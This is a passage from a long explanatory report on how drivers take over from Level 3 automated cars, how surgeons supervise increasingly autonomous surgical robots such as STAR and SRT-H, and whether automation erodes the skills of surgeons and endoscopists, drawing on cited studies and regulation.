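The evidence is weakest for the drivers who might be slowest to take over. Zhang and colleagues could not analyse drowsiness or the length of the automated drive because many studies did not report them. Liang and colleagues distinguish drowsiness, a strong inclination to sleep, from fatigue, a mental or physical exhaustion that can come from long, monotonous monitoring. Either could make it harder for a driver to regain awareness of the road. A Level 3 driver on a two-hour motorway journey might have both, but the drivers in the BMW simulator had been riding for only about a quarter of an hour.

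In a more recent experiment, 15 people typed text messages for only 40 to 60 seconds before an alarm (Levendovics, Drexler and colleagues, 2025, *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover*). This design is more useful for studying the quality of a takeover. The researchers adapted the console of a da Vinci surgical robot into a driving simulator because it can detect whether someone is looking at the screen. In some trials, a pedestrian stepped out in front of the car, and the alarm sounded 3 seconds before the car would reach that point. In others, the alarm was false and the pedestrian stayed on the pavement. A driver who braked hard every time would take over quickly but be wrong in half of the situations, so the researchers also asked participants what they had noticed.

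Nearly all the studies in the meta-analysis used simulators, where a crash hurts nobody and drivers may feel less urgency. Participants also knew they were in an experiment, and most studies tested them more than once, so they may have been more prepared for an alert than somebody whose own car has driven without trouble for months. Simulators are better for finding which conditions slow people down than for predicting how many seconds an owner will need to take over.

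Data from real cars can mislead in the opposite direction. Liang and colleagues calculated an average takeover time of only 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. Manufacturers' prototypes usually carry trained test drivers whose job is to watch the road, so this figure is a poor guide to how quickly a customer reading a newspaper would take over.

### How long the warning should be

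Researchers have not agreed on how much warning a driver needs. Liang and colleagues list eleven studies whose recommendations range from 5 to 15 seconds. In ten of these, the recommended warning exceeds the average takeover time by an average margin of 6 seconds. Liang and colleagues suggest that the best margin may be two to three times the takeover time.

This estimate is less reliable than it looks because in eight of the eleven studies, the recommended warning was at least as long as the longest one tested. A study that tests only 4 and 7 seconds and finds that 7 works better does not show whether 12 would work better still. The average margin therefore partly reflects which warning lengths researchers chose to test.

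Warnings can also be too long. A driver who looks up and sees an empty road may take an early alert for a false alarm and go back to her film. Liang and colleagues propose that cars should adapt the warning to the situation:

warning time = predicted takeover time + safety margin

A driver holding a tablet in heavy traffic would get more warning than one already looking at the road. But the car can lengthen the warning only if it detects the problem earlier. Gold and colleagues note that sensor range limits the time available, and at 75 mph each extra second requires another 33.5 metres of range.

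### What UN Regulation 157 requires

The main international rules for Level 3 motorway driving deal with this limit by making the car responsible for sudden dangers. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane-keeping on roads that have a physical barrier between opposing traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists. The first version, which took effect in January 2021, allowed up to 60 km/h. The maximum speed rose to 130 km/h (81 mph) in January 2023.

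The regulation distinguishes three kinds of response:

- **A transition demand** asks the driver to take over. The reason may be something the car knew about in advance, such as an exit, or something it did not, such as bad weather or missing lane markings.
- **A minimum risk manoeuvre** reduces the danger if she does not respond, or if the car or the system has a severe failure. The car may stop on the hard shoulder or in its own lane.
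- **An emergency manoeuvre** is the car's own attempt to avoid or soften an imminent collision.

A collision counts as imminent if the car would have to brake at 5 m/s² or more to avoid it. At 75 mph, a car braking at 5 m/s² needs about 112 metres to stop (*v*²/(2*a*), where *v* is its speed and *a* its deceleration). The car would travel 91 of those metres before a driver with an average takeover time did anything, so it makes sense for the car to do the braking.

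The driver has more time when the danger is not imminent. The regulation is usually said to require at least ten seconds of warning before a car may begin its fallback stop for an unresponsive driver. At 75 mph, the car would travel 335 metres during the warning. If it then slowed at 4 m/s², it would take another 140 metres to stop, for a total of 475. Ten seconds is well above the average takeover time but shorter than the slowest times Eriksson and Stanton recorded. Those drivers were in no hurry, and a more insistent alert might have made them faster.

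Stopping the car protects an unresponsive driver from hazards ahead but may expose her to traffic from behind. A car stopped in its lane is the kind of obstacle that the two Fords using BlueCruise hit at over 70 mph.

The regulation also helps with the early steps of a takeover. When the car issues a transition demand, its built-in screens must stop showing films or anything else unrelated to driving. This removes one distraction, but the driver may still be holding a phone or a book. She can override the system at any time, so she keeps authority over the driving, although the car controls when her free time ends.

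### Why carmakers are withdrawing Level 3

Few people can buy a car that works this way. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) reported in April that BMW and Mercedes-Benz still had Level 3 systems on the market, but in very limited availability, and that both were retreating:

| System | Where it worked | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mercedes Drive Pilot, Europe | Approved German motorways, at up to 95 km/h | Expected to disappear with the updated S-Class and EQS |
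| Mercedes Drive Pilot, United States | Some highways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight, at up to 40 mph | Missing from the updated S-Class |
| BMW Personal Pilot L3 | Germany, in narrow conditions | BMW is dropping it from the updated 7 Series |
| Stellantis AutoDrive | Not on sale | Stellantis shelved it in 2025 |

According to Jacobs, in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*, Drive Pilot was the only Level 3 system that US drivers could buy. In Japan, Honda sold the first Level 3 car in 2021. Manufacturers from China to North America still say they intend to pursue Level 3, according to S&P Global. China prohibits hands-free driving even at that level, so a driver there would already have her hands on the wheel when the alert came. This would shorten the third step of a takeover, but she would still have just as much to understand.

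The companies' explanations concern money and usefulness. Joachim Post, BMW's head of research and development, said in March 2026 that demand was too low to make Level 3 profitable, but that BMW would pursue it if that changed. In Europe the equipment cost €6,000 to €7,000. Mercedes charged its US customers $2,500 a year on top of the price of the hardware. A Mercedes spokesman told The Verge that the company did not want to offer a system with little benefit to customers, and that he expected a more useful one within two or three years.

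National laws limited the market further. United Nations records list 57 parties to Regulation 157, but according to S&P Global only a few countries, including Germany, Croatia and the Czech Republic, have adopted the 130 km/h version into national law. Manufacturers also face liability for what happens while a Level 3 system is driving.

None of this shows that owners failed to take over safely. The versions that sold poorly were among the easiest to take over from. At 40 mph, a car covers 49 metres in 2.72 seconds, compared with 91 metres at motorway speed, and can then stop in about 32 metres if it brakes at 5 m/s². A system that works at motorway speed would be useful on far more journeys, but would leave a driver who is slow to take over much less room for error.

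### Should carmakers skip Level 3?

FleetPoint's *BMW and Mercedes are pausing eyes-off Level 3 autonomy* reports that the difficulty of handing over control has led some people in the industry to doubt whether Level 3 is viable. One way to put their doubt is that Level 3 is either unsafe or unnecessary. A driver who has been reading cannot reliably deal with a danger only a few seconds away, so the car has to. But a car that can deal with every such danger, and can always bring itself to safety, no longer needs the driver as a fallback and is really at Level 4.

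The dilemma is a good argument against any Level 3 car that relies on its driver in an emergency. It is weaker against a car that handles emergencies itself and asks for help with roadworks or an exit. The driver can then continue a journey that the car would otherwise have to end. A car might also be able to stop safely enough in a slow traffic jam but not in the fast lane of a motorway. Level 3 is easier to defend in the jam, where other drivers expect cars to stop.

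BMW and Mercedes are moving from Level 3 to more capable Level 2 systems, which can steer on many more roads. In the Level 2 trials and crashes, many drivers stopped watching the road, which casts doubt on FleetPoint's claim that this approach avoids the handover problem by keeping the driver engaged. Drivers who stop watching may have to take over without a request from the car, as the San Antonio driver did.

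The move from Level 3 to the new Level 2 systems also takes away the driver's freedom to do other things while the car drives. A Level 3 driver can legally answer messages, as long as she stays awake and stops when the car signals her to take over. The new Level 2 systems may do more of the driving on more roads, but she has to supervise all of it.

Skipping to Level 4 would remove the dependence on the driver, but not every takeover. A car that drives itself only on motorways still has to hand over control at the exit if its owner wants to go further. The owner could take 25 seconds to put a newspaper away, or sleep past the exit, and the car would have to find somewhere safe to stop.

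## What surgical robots decide and how surgeons supervise them

With most surgical robots, the surgeon makes every movement herself, so she never has to take over from the machine as a driver does from a Level 3 car. A few robots carry out a plan while she watches, and some experimental ones also make choices during the operation. Whoever supervises these robots has to stay attentive and be ready to take over, much as a driver does, but under very different conditions.

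### Copying a movement and carrying out a plan

In teleoperation, which the da Vinci uses, the surgeon sits at a console, looks at the picture from an endoscope (a camera inside the patient) and moves a pair of handles that control the instruments.

The TSolution One, which prepares bone for hip and knee replacements, works differently:

1. Planning software designs the procedure around the patient's anatomy.
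2. The surgeon checks the plan and approves it.
3. She registers the anatomy, which means matching the plan to the position of the real bone.
4. The robot mills the bone while she watches the cutting tool and a monitor.

During the last step, the surgeon's main decision is whether to let the robot continue. The operation can be planned this far ahead because bone keeps its shape and the surgical team can hold it still. "Bones don't bend," the engineer Aleks Attanasio said in Knowable Magazine's *Handing the surgeon’s scalpel to a robot*. Because intestines do bend, a robot that stitches them has to keep checking whether its plan still fits.

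### What the FDA has cleared

Lee and colleagues searched US Food and Drug Administration records from 2015 to 2023 and found 49 surgical robots:

| Level | Robots | Share | Robots with clinical test data | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, robot assistance | 42 | 86% | 13 | The da Vinci |
| 2, task autonomy | 4 | 8% | 3 | The AquaBeam; a robot that helps steer catheters |
| 3, conditional autonomy | 3 | 6% | 3 | The TSolution One; a prostate biopsy robot; a hair transplant robot |
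| 4 and 5 | 0 | 0% | – | – |

The robots at Level 3 are not new. The FDA first cleared two of them in 2011 and the third in 2015.

Robots at Levels 2 and 3 make up 14 percent of the models but probably a much smaller share of robotic operations. Surgeons performed about 3.15 million da Vinci procedures worldwide in 2025, according to company figures cited in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026).

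Manufacturers of 44 of the 49 robots used a clearance route that requires showing that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Lee and colleagues worry that a series of such comparisons could let through a much more complex machine, because each model only has to resemble an earlier one. They found machine learning in the FDA submissions for only two robots, which used it to help with tasks such as controlling the camera and taking measurements. Three more were marketed as using it.

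### Why experts give the same robot different levels

In *Surgery 4.0*, Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026) argue that Level 4 surgery is already routine. One of their examples is laser eye surgery to correct vision. The surgeon sets the parameters and docks the eye to the machine, and lasers then cut a flap in the cornea and reshape the tissue beneath it in a programmed sequence. They also put robotic bone milling at Level 4, although Lee and colleagues put one bone-milling robot, the TSolution One, at Level 3. They describe pacemakers and implanted defibrillators as Level 5 "in all but name" because these devices sense, decide and act for years without a clinician.

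Part of the disagreement comes from the definition of Level 4. *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis* (Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues, 2022) gives two versions. In one, the robot makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision. In the other, it carries out complete procedures from plans a human has approved. The eye laser fits the second version much better than the first, because the surgeon has already made the medical decisions. Bone milling fits neither very well, because it is only one part of a joint replacement.

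Gumbs and colleagues emphasise whether the machine or the surgeon's hand alters the tissue. That test should also put the AquaBeam at Level 4, two levels above Lee and colleagues' rating. The two papers can assign these robots different levels even if they agree about everything the robots do.

Researchers still disagree over whether the da Vinci belongs at Level 0 or Level 1. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, a 2026 review, puts most commercial systems at Level 0.

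A robot's autonomy level is therefore a poor guide to how much the surgeon decides. The eye laser makes all the cuts, but the surgeon plans them beforehand. A robot that held the instruments less often but chose which vessel to cut would leave the surgeon with less authority.

### How STAR stitches intestine

The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot, or STAR, sews two cut ends of intestine together through small openings in the abdomen. One robotic arm holds a motorised suturing tool and another holds a pair of cameras. Saeidi and colleagues describe how the robot and its operator share the work:

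1. The operator marks the tissue with spots that show up in near-infrared light, then asks for a plan.
2. A neural network follows the spots and detects the pause between breaths, when the intestine is still.
3. STAR drafts two plans and checks whether its tool would collide with the tissue. If a plan is unusable, it makes another.
4. The operator chooses between evenly spaced stitches and a version with extra stitches in the corners, where leaks are harder to prevent.
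5. STAR places a stitch, waits for an assistant to clear the loose thread, and pulls it tight.
6. It scans the tissue again. If anything has moved by more than 3 millimetres, it tells the operator to start a new plan. Otherwise it suggests keeping the old one.
7. If a stitch has missed, the operator adjusts the tool's position and has the robot repeat it.

The surgeon or operator no longer makes the hand movements but still chooses the plan and can reject a stitch. Saeidi and colleagues first tested STAR on synthetic intestine, comparing it with surgeons who used a da Vinci robot or hand-held instruments. They then tested it on four live pigs, with a fifth sewn by hand for comparison.

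| | Stitches | Extra attempts per stitch | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAR, synthetic tissue | 118 | 0.17 | 55 min |
| Surgeons with a da Vinci, synthetic tissue | 139 | 0.44 | 32 min |
| Surgeons by hand, synthetic tissue | 111 | 1.03 | 51 min |
| STAR, live pigs | 86 | 0.34 | 62 min |
| Surgeon by hand, one live pig | 21 | 0.43 | 26 min |

STAR placed 83 percent of its stitches without correction in synthetic tissue and 66 percent in the pigs. Knowable Magazine's account of the pig operations gives the 83 percent figure, which overstates the robot's performance in live tissue. The task was harder in the pigs because the animals differed in size and their tissue swelled and moved more.

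Even the 66 percent overstates how independently STAR worked in the pigs. For safety, the researchers had the operator fine-tune the robot's position before the first stitch and approve the firing of the needle. The percentage also covers every stitch the operator did not correct, which would include any faulty ones she missed.

STAR's stitches in synthetic tissue were more evenly spaced than the surgeons', which should help to prevent leaks, but the tests in pigs are not strong evidence that it did. After a week, two of STAR's four joins held only up to 0.12 and 0.23 psi, while the other two and the hand-sewn join reached 1.2 psi, the limit of the test. Saeidi and colleagues conclude that STAR could match expert surgeons at making a leak-free join, but four animals and a single comparison are weak support for that conclusion.

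Keeping a human involved in planning and supervision added almost 20 minutes to each join in the synthetic tissue, which accounted for most of the difference in time between STAR and the da Vinci.

### How SRT-H corrects its own mistakes

STAR follows rules that engineers wrote and uses machine learning for tasks such as tracking the patient's breathing. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) used demonstrations to train a robot to clip and cut the tubes that connect the gallbladder to the rest of the body, which is one part of a gallbladder removal.

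SRT-H consists of two policies, programs that turn what the robot senses into what it does next. The high-level policy produces an instruction for the current task, a corrective instruction such as "move the left gripper closer to me", and a flag that indicates which of the two to use. The low-level policy follows the selected instruction to move the arms. If a gripper misses the gallbladder, the high-level policy can switch to corrective instructions until the gripper is in position, then return to the task.

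According to the *SRT-H* project page, the researchers trained the system on about 18,000 demonstrations recorded on more than 30 pig gallbladders. In some of these, they deliberately set up mistakes, such as a missed grasp, and showed the robot how to recover.

They then tested SRT-H on eight gallbladders it had not encountered before, all removed from the animals. It succeeded on all eight without human intervention. ZME Science reports that each trial had 17 steps and that the robot corrected itself an average of six times per trial.

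Self-correction matters because small risks add up over a long procedure. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, the chance of completing all 17 is:

chance of success = *p*<sup>17</sup>

A robot that gets 99 percent of its steps right would complete the whole sequence only 84 percent of the time. To complete it 95 percent of the time, the robot would need to get 99.7 percent of its steps right. A robot that can recover from a missed grasp doesn't need to be that accurate on the first attempt.

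A robot can succeed eight times in a row and still have a substantial failure rate. One that succeeded only 69 percent of the time would have about a 5 percent chance of such a run.

The experiment also left out much of what makes an operation difficult. A gallbladder on a bench does not move with the patient's breathing or bleed when the robot makes a wrong cut. The researchers added red dye to imitate blood, which tested whether SRT-H could cope with a change in appearance but not whether it could stop bleeding. According to The Robot Report, the team would like to attempt a complete autonomous operation in future.

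The trials also did not test supervision, since no human intervened. Axel Krieger, one of the researchers, told Science Friday that the surgeon would be the supervisor. Because SRT-H plans in ordinary language, she might be able to correct it by speaking, which the project page presents as an important goal. She would then direct the operation while the robot controlled the instruments, although a correction about placing a clip would have to come before the robot closed it.

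### Experiments on live rabbits

In September 2026, Yee and colleagues reported removing the appendix from live rabbits with a robot that had learned from surgeons. They attached sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded 849 usable demonstrations on four rabbits. They then tested the resulting policy on four other rabbits, using an instrument that cuts tissue by passing an electric current through it.

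The policy completed three of the four operations. In the fourth, one arm was in an awkward position at the handover, and a safety program stopped the arm before the policy could act. The surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the one-week observation period.

The surgeon pressed a key to tell the robot whether it was approaching the tissue, lifting it, approaching the cut, or cutting, a decision that SRT-H makes for itself. The researchers had built a program to recognise these phases from video, but it agreed with the surgeon only 24.6 percent of the time. Within each phase, the policy moved both arms and requested the cutting current.

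The policy did better than the human operators on one measure of safety, which was how far an instrument strayed sideways from the point where it enters the body. Such movement can damage the abdominal wall. The instrument never strayed more than 0.84 millimetres under the policy, and every reading above the 5-millimetre safety limit that day came while a human was controlling the arms. However, the policy was in control for only 66 seconds across the three operations.

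Surgeons still make most of these decisions when robots operate on humans. Yang and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that robots with artificial intelligence still mainly assist clinicians and have not fundamentally changed clinical practice. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery*, a review from August, names STAR's operations on pigs as the most advanced preclinical example of autonomous surgery.

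### How supervising surgery differs from supervising a car

Surgery usually moves more slowly than traffic. STAR took nearly three minutes per stitch in the pigs, which gave its operator time to examine each one. But in the rabbits, the policy applied the cutting current for only 3.0 to 4.6 seconds in each operation. If the surgeon had taken 2.7 seconds to intervene, as drivers do on average when taking over, more than half of the burning would have been over before she could stop it. A surgeon who is already watching with a finger on the switch should be quicker than a driver reading a newspaper, but she still has to recognise the mistake.

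The surgeon also may not be able to repair a robot's mistake. A driver can often steer a drifting car back into its lane, but a surgeon cannot undo a cut to the wrong duct by reversing the robot's movement. In one SRT-H trial, the robot moved the clip applier towards both tubes when it should have clipped only one, then corrected itself. The same mistake with scissors would be much harder to correct.

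A surgical robot can stop moving almost at once, but stopping doesn't make the patient safe. Level 4 cars can pull over because a parked car with its passengers inside is usually in a stable condition. A patient with a half-divided artery isn't stable, and somebody has to finish the cut or stop the bleeding. The failed rabbit operation ended when stopping was easiest, before the robot had touched any tissue. Yang and colleagues suggest that robotic catheters should pause when they detect a fault, and that local staff should learn how and when to intervene. Pausing helps little in a small hospital if the only person who can do the next step is a specialist in another city.

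The surgeon's view is limited too, because a surgeon at a console depends mainly on the endoscope, while a driver can look out of any window. STAR planned its stitches from a three-dimensional model of the tissue, but its operator supervised from a flat picture. Saeidi and colleagues considered the picture sufficient, and operators used it to correct 49 stitches in the two experiments. The operators might have found it harder to judge distance from the camera, which the robot could measure.

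Unlike a driver alone in her car, a surgeon has the advantage of a team. While the surgeon watches the robot, an anaesthetist watches the patient's heart and breathing, and an assistant beside the patient may see a problem outside the camera's view. However, the team may still fail to check the robot, because automation bias affects teams too.

### Who decides when the surgeon steps in

*Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) distinguishes two ways to return control to a human. The human can decide when to intervene, but must then watch continuously and predict what the robot will do next. Or the robot can ask for help when it is uncertain. The first resembles Level 2 driving and the second Level 3. The researchers tried the second on a surgical robot that handled soft tissue, with real people taking over.

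A request for help relieves the surgeon of constant monitoring only if the robot can detect when it needs help. In earlier tests on a rabbit cadaver, Yee and colleagues' phase-recognition program typically jumped to the final phase by mistake within about 10 seconds. The images were unlike those it had learned from. Because the phases always occur in the same order, the researchers had designed the program's estimate to move only forwards, so it could not return to an earlier phase.

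Surgical robots can also wait for permission before an irreversible step, which a car rarely has time to do. In the pigs, STAR's operator had to give approval before the needle fired. In the rabbits, the current could flow only if the policy's signal for it was strong enough and came twice in a row, the jaws of the cutting instrument were closed, the system was armed, and an operator's safety switch allowed it.

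Approval gives the surgeon real authority if she has the time and information to refuse. It protects the patient less if the surgeon approves by habit. The operator in the pig experiments had good reason to check carefully because about a third of the stitches needed correction.

### What is known about surgeons taking over

Well over a hundred studies have measured how drivers take back control from automated cars, but there is little such evidence for surgeons. The 2022 review *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* found that researchers rarely assess how well an automated system hands control back to a surgeon, even though the review considers time the most crucial factor in a handover. A direct test would have surgeons supervise an automated task long enough to get used to it, make the robot fail without warning, and measure how soon the surgeons noticed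 and how much tissue the robot damaged before they did.

Experiments on robotic assistants have mostly measured whether automation makes the work faster or easier. *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (2025), a systematic review, includes many robots that move the endoscopic camera for the surgeon. In a study with 10 participants, one such robot reduced task time by about 25 percent and also reduced workload. Another helped less experienced surgeons most. When a robot controls the camera, the surgeon can concentrate on operating. These results therefore support the complementary view for this limited job, but they do not show what happens when the camera fails.

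Short trials are particularly unlikely to reveal complacency. In *Automating Endoscope Motion in Robotic Surgery*, 12 doctors had five minutes to get used to an automatic camera before the experiment. Such a trial can show whether doctors find the camera usable, but not whether they would still check its work after a hundred operations.

The closest evidence about when experienced supervisors intervene comes from a robot navigating a map. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) compared novices with intermediate and experienced users in four scenarios, each with a point at which the robot would fail. Novices stepped in when they saw obvious trouble, such as the robot stalling near a wall. People with more experience waited until closer to the failure point because they knew the robot might recover on its own.

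The same habit could help or harm a surgeon. With a robot like SRT-H, which made about six corrections in every trial, a supervisor who intervened every time it faltered would keep interrupting work that was about to succeed. A supervisor who had seen it recover hundreds of times might also wait when it made a mistake it could not correct. The navigation study cannot show which is more likely in an operating room, where waiting can do far more harm than it does when a robot is stuck beside a wall.

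In another study, *Resuscitation during robotic-assisted pelvic surgery*, surgical teams practised responding to a cardiac arrest in the middle of a robotic operation. They took an average of 58 seconds to begin cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) in the first round and 32 seconds in the third. Detaching the robot from the patient took 21 seconds with a da Vinci and 41 seconds with another system, but this difference had no statistically detectable effect on how soon CPR began.

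This exercise measured only part of a takeover, because the robot had not failed and nobody had to work out what an automated system had been doing. But the teams became much faster with practice, which suggests that hospitals should rehearse taking over from an automated robot as well. The practiced teams still needed about half a minute, far longer than the few seconds in which a robot can make a cut.

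Such rehearsals would become more important as robots improve. STAR's operator corrected about seven stitches in each pig, so she practiced often and had little reason to assume the next stitch would be right. Justin Opfermann, who helped design STAR, told Knowable Magazine in 2022 that newer, unpublished trials had success rates in the high 90s. At 98 percent, an operator would correct a stitch in fewer than half of her operations. According to the magazine, operators may eventually only need to approve the plan and watch. If surgeons respond as people did in the studies of complacency, they will by then check each stitch less carefully and usually approve what the robot proposes.

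## How automation affects the skills of surgeons, clinicians and drivers

A surgeon who notices that a robot has placed a stitch badly still has to be able to place a better one. Automation can leave her unable to do so in three ways:

- **Fading.** She once had the skill, but it weakens because a machine now does the work.
- **Never learning.** She trained after the machine arrived and got too little practice. In *The New York Times*, the physician Adam Rodman calls this "never-skilling", according to The New York Times' *Are AI tools making doctors worse at their jobs?* (2025).
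- **Replacement.** She becomes good at something else, such as operating from a console, and stops doing the older task.

A person whose skill has faded may not realise it, because she remembers being good at the job. But she can probably recover the skill faster than a beginner could learn it. Someone who never learned the skill has nothing to recover, though her qualifications may look the same as everyone else's. It is hardest to notice when a machine has replaced a person's skill, because she may perform better than ever until the machine stops working.

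### How residents lost practice to the console

Matt Beane, who studies work and technology at the University of California, Santa Barbara, spent two years comparing how surgical residents learned robotic surgery and open surgery, in which the surgeon works directly through a large incision. For *Shadow Learning* (2018), he observed both kinds of surgery at five sites and interviewed people about training at 13 leading US teaching hospitals.

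He found that the traditional way of learning worked well in open surgery. Residents took part in operations and did more as they improved. The surgeon had a reason to include them, because an open operation needs more than one pair of hands.

From a da Vinci console, one surgeon can control the camera and all the instruments. Beane explained on KevinMD (2018) that surgeons let residents operate much less because they did not need their help. He told UC Santa Barbara that residents got "ten to twenty times less practice". Some had only five or ten minutes at the controls during a procedure, according to InsideHook's *Med Students Are Not Getting Trained Well in Robotic Surgery*.

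The practice residents did get was also worse, because surgeons criticized them constantly and publicly and repeatedly took back control. Residents who lose control of the console have nothing to do, whereas in open surgery they can still help after giving up the scalpel. One resident compared it to being "like a kid sitting in the corner with a dunce cap".

Beane estimated that at most one resident in five at top institutions was learning robotic surgery successfully. In IEEE Spectrum's *Medical training in the robotics age leaves tomorrow's surgeons short on skills* (2022), he described how they managed it:

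- Some specialised in robotics very early, often in medical school, at the expense of everything else.
- Some spent their spare time on simulators and watching videos of operations.
- Some ended up operating with little supervision, on cases at the edge of their ability.

Beane called these practices "shadow learning" because they went against the norms of medical training. A resident who specialises early learns less about other kinds of surgery, and one who practises without supervision may struggle while operating on a patient. Beane pointed out in The Conversation that the residents who did not learn well could still legally perform robotic surgery when they finished training.

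He based his estimate of one in five on observation and interviews rather than a test, and he did not compare how the residents' later patients fared. Robotic surgery has become more common since his fieldwork, so residents may now see more of it. But they would not necessarily get more time at the controls, because the surgeon still would not need their help.

The da Vinci robot makes no surgical decisions, but residents lost practice because it allowed the senior surgeon to do the whole operation herself. The zero-sum view cannot explain this loss, since the machine had gained almost no autonomy. The case shows that keeping a robot's autonomy low is not enough to protect the skills of the people around it. It does not refute the zero-sum view, though, because a more autonomous robot might take practice away from the senior surgeon too.

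### When the surgeon has to abandon the robot

If a robotic operation goes badly, the surgeon may have to "convert", which means removing the robot and finishing by open surgery. She then needs open surgery skills that she can't practise during successful robotic operations.

Suppose a surgeon performs 100 open operations of one kind each year. If she starts using a robot for all of them and has to convert to open surgery in two cases, those two are her only open practice that year, and they are probably two of the most difficult patients. A better robot might halve conversions, which would be good for patients in general but would leave her with one open operation a year.

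Surgeons who trained before robots arrived can draw on years of experience with open surgery, even if it has faded, but their successors may have much less. Residents who learned robotics by specialising early could be in the weakest position, because they gave up other training to become skilled at the console. Beane did not test how these residents performed after a conversion to open surgery.

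This calculation probably overstates the loss for surgery as a whole. Some robotic operations replace keyhole surgery, in which the surgeon works through small incisions with hand-held instruments, so they don't reduce practice in open surgery. Surgeons may also perform other operations by open surgery, and some of that experience should carry over.

### Endoscopists before and after AI

The most widely discussed evidence that medical skills fade comes from colonoscopy. An endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can now mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues examined how well endoscopists performed without the software after getting used to it (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025).

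Four Polish centres introduced the software in late 2021 as part of a trial that switched it on or off by date. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies from about the three months before its introduction with those from about the three months after, leaving out the first 100 at each centre after the software arrived. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

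| | Before AI | After, with AI off | After, with AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Colonoscopies that found an adenoma or cancer | 226 | 145 | 186 |
| Detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

The unaided detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31 percent lower (odds ratio 0.69, confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). The average number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, was almost the same before (0.062 per colonoscopy) and after (0.063).

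### Why the fall may not be a loss of skill

The study was observational. While it was under way, on January 1, 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Patients from the waiting lists may have been less likely to have adenomas for reasons the researchers did not record.

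The endoscopists may also have hurried more. The study can't rule this out because it has no data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation and longer-term trends to the possible explanations. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against blaming AI alone.

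The results give further reason to doubt that lost skill explains the decline. Even with the software on, the detection rate was 25.3 percent, down from 28.4 percent before, although chance could explain that difference. If the endoscopists had lost only their unaided skill, software that finds polyps well should have made up for much of the loss. A change in patients or working pace would lower detection with or without the software.

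The five women among the 19 endoscopists also account for about two-thirds of the overall fall. They performed about a quarter of the unaided colonoscopies, and their detection rate dropped from 37.5 to 22.4 percent. The men's rate went from 25.2 to 22.4 percent, a change small enough to be due to chance. The women had started with a much higher rate, and an unusually good three months is often followed by more ordinary ones. Budzyń and colleagues mention this effect, called regression to the mean, as a possible reason why the centres with the highest initial rates saw the largest falls.

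Lack of practice is an especially weak explanation, because the endoscopists still performed 648 colonoscopies without AI in the second period, only 147 fewer than in the first. People with decades of experience would probably not forget how to spot an adenoma while still doing that many.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that relying on the software made endoscopists less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they worked without it. In an experiment they cite, endoscopists moved their eyes less while using such software. If this explanation is right, the endoscopists may have changed their habits without losing the underlying ability, though patients could still be harmed.

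### A second trial finds no lasting effect

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each endoscopist worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Before the trial, seven had performed between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies, and six had performed more than 1,000. The researchers measured how often the endoscopists found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or larger.

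| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced endoscopists did better with AI. After its removal, their performance was not clearly different from at the start, once the researchers adjusted for differences between endoscopists (odds ratio 1.03, confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). The experienced group's performance did not change significantly at any stage.

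Pedersen and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the two studies. When researchers measured the endoscopists' unaided work, those in Poland were still using AI on other days, whereas those in Norway had stopped. Any harm might therefore be temporary, which would fit a change in habits better than a loss of skill.

The experienced Norwegians may also have relied on AI too little for it to affect their skills, since it did not help them. The trial excluded polyps under 5 millimetres, so if the Polish endoscopists were missing mainly small ones, a similar decline in Norway could have gone unnoticed.

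The results may be compatible. For the experienced Norwegians, the odds ratio after AI was 0.93, with a confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end corresponds to a fall from 28 to roughly 23 percent, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The trial therefore makes a large lasting loss less likely but does not rule out a moderate one.

The trial also doesn't settle whether AI leads to never-skilling, where someone who has the software from her first day might never learn to search the bowel systematically. Even the less experienced endoscopists had performed at least 100 colonoscopies before they used AI in the trial. Three of the seven performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final stage, so there is little evidence about them individually.

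Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided detection did not decline after the software was introduced. Endoscopists who already detected many adenomas improved faster, while those who detected few showed no significant change. However, endoscopists may improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI.

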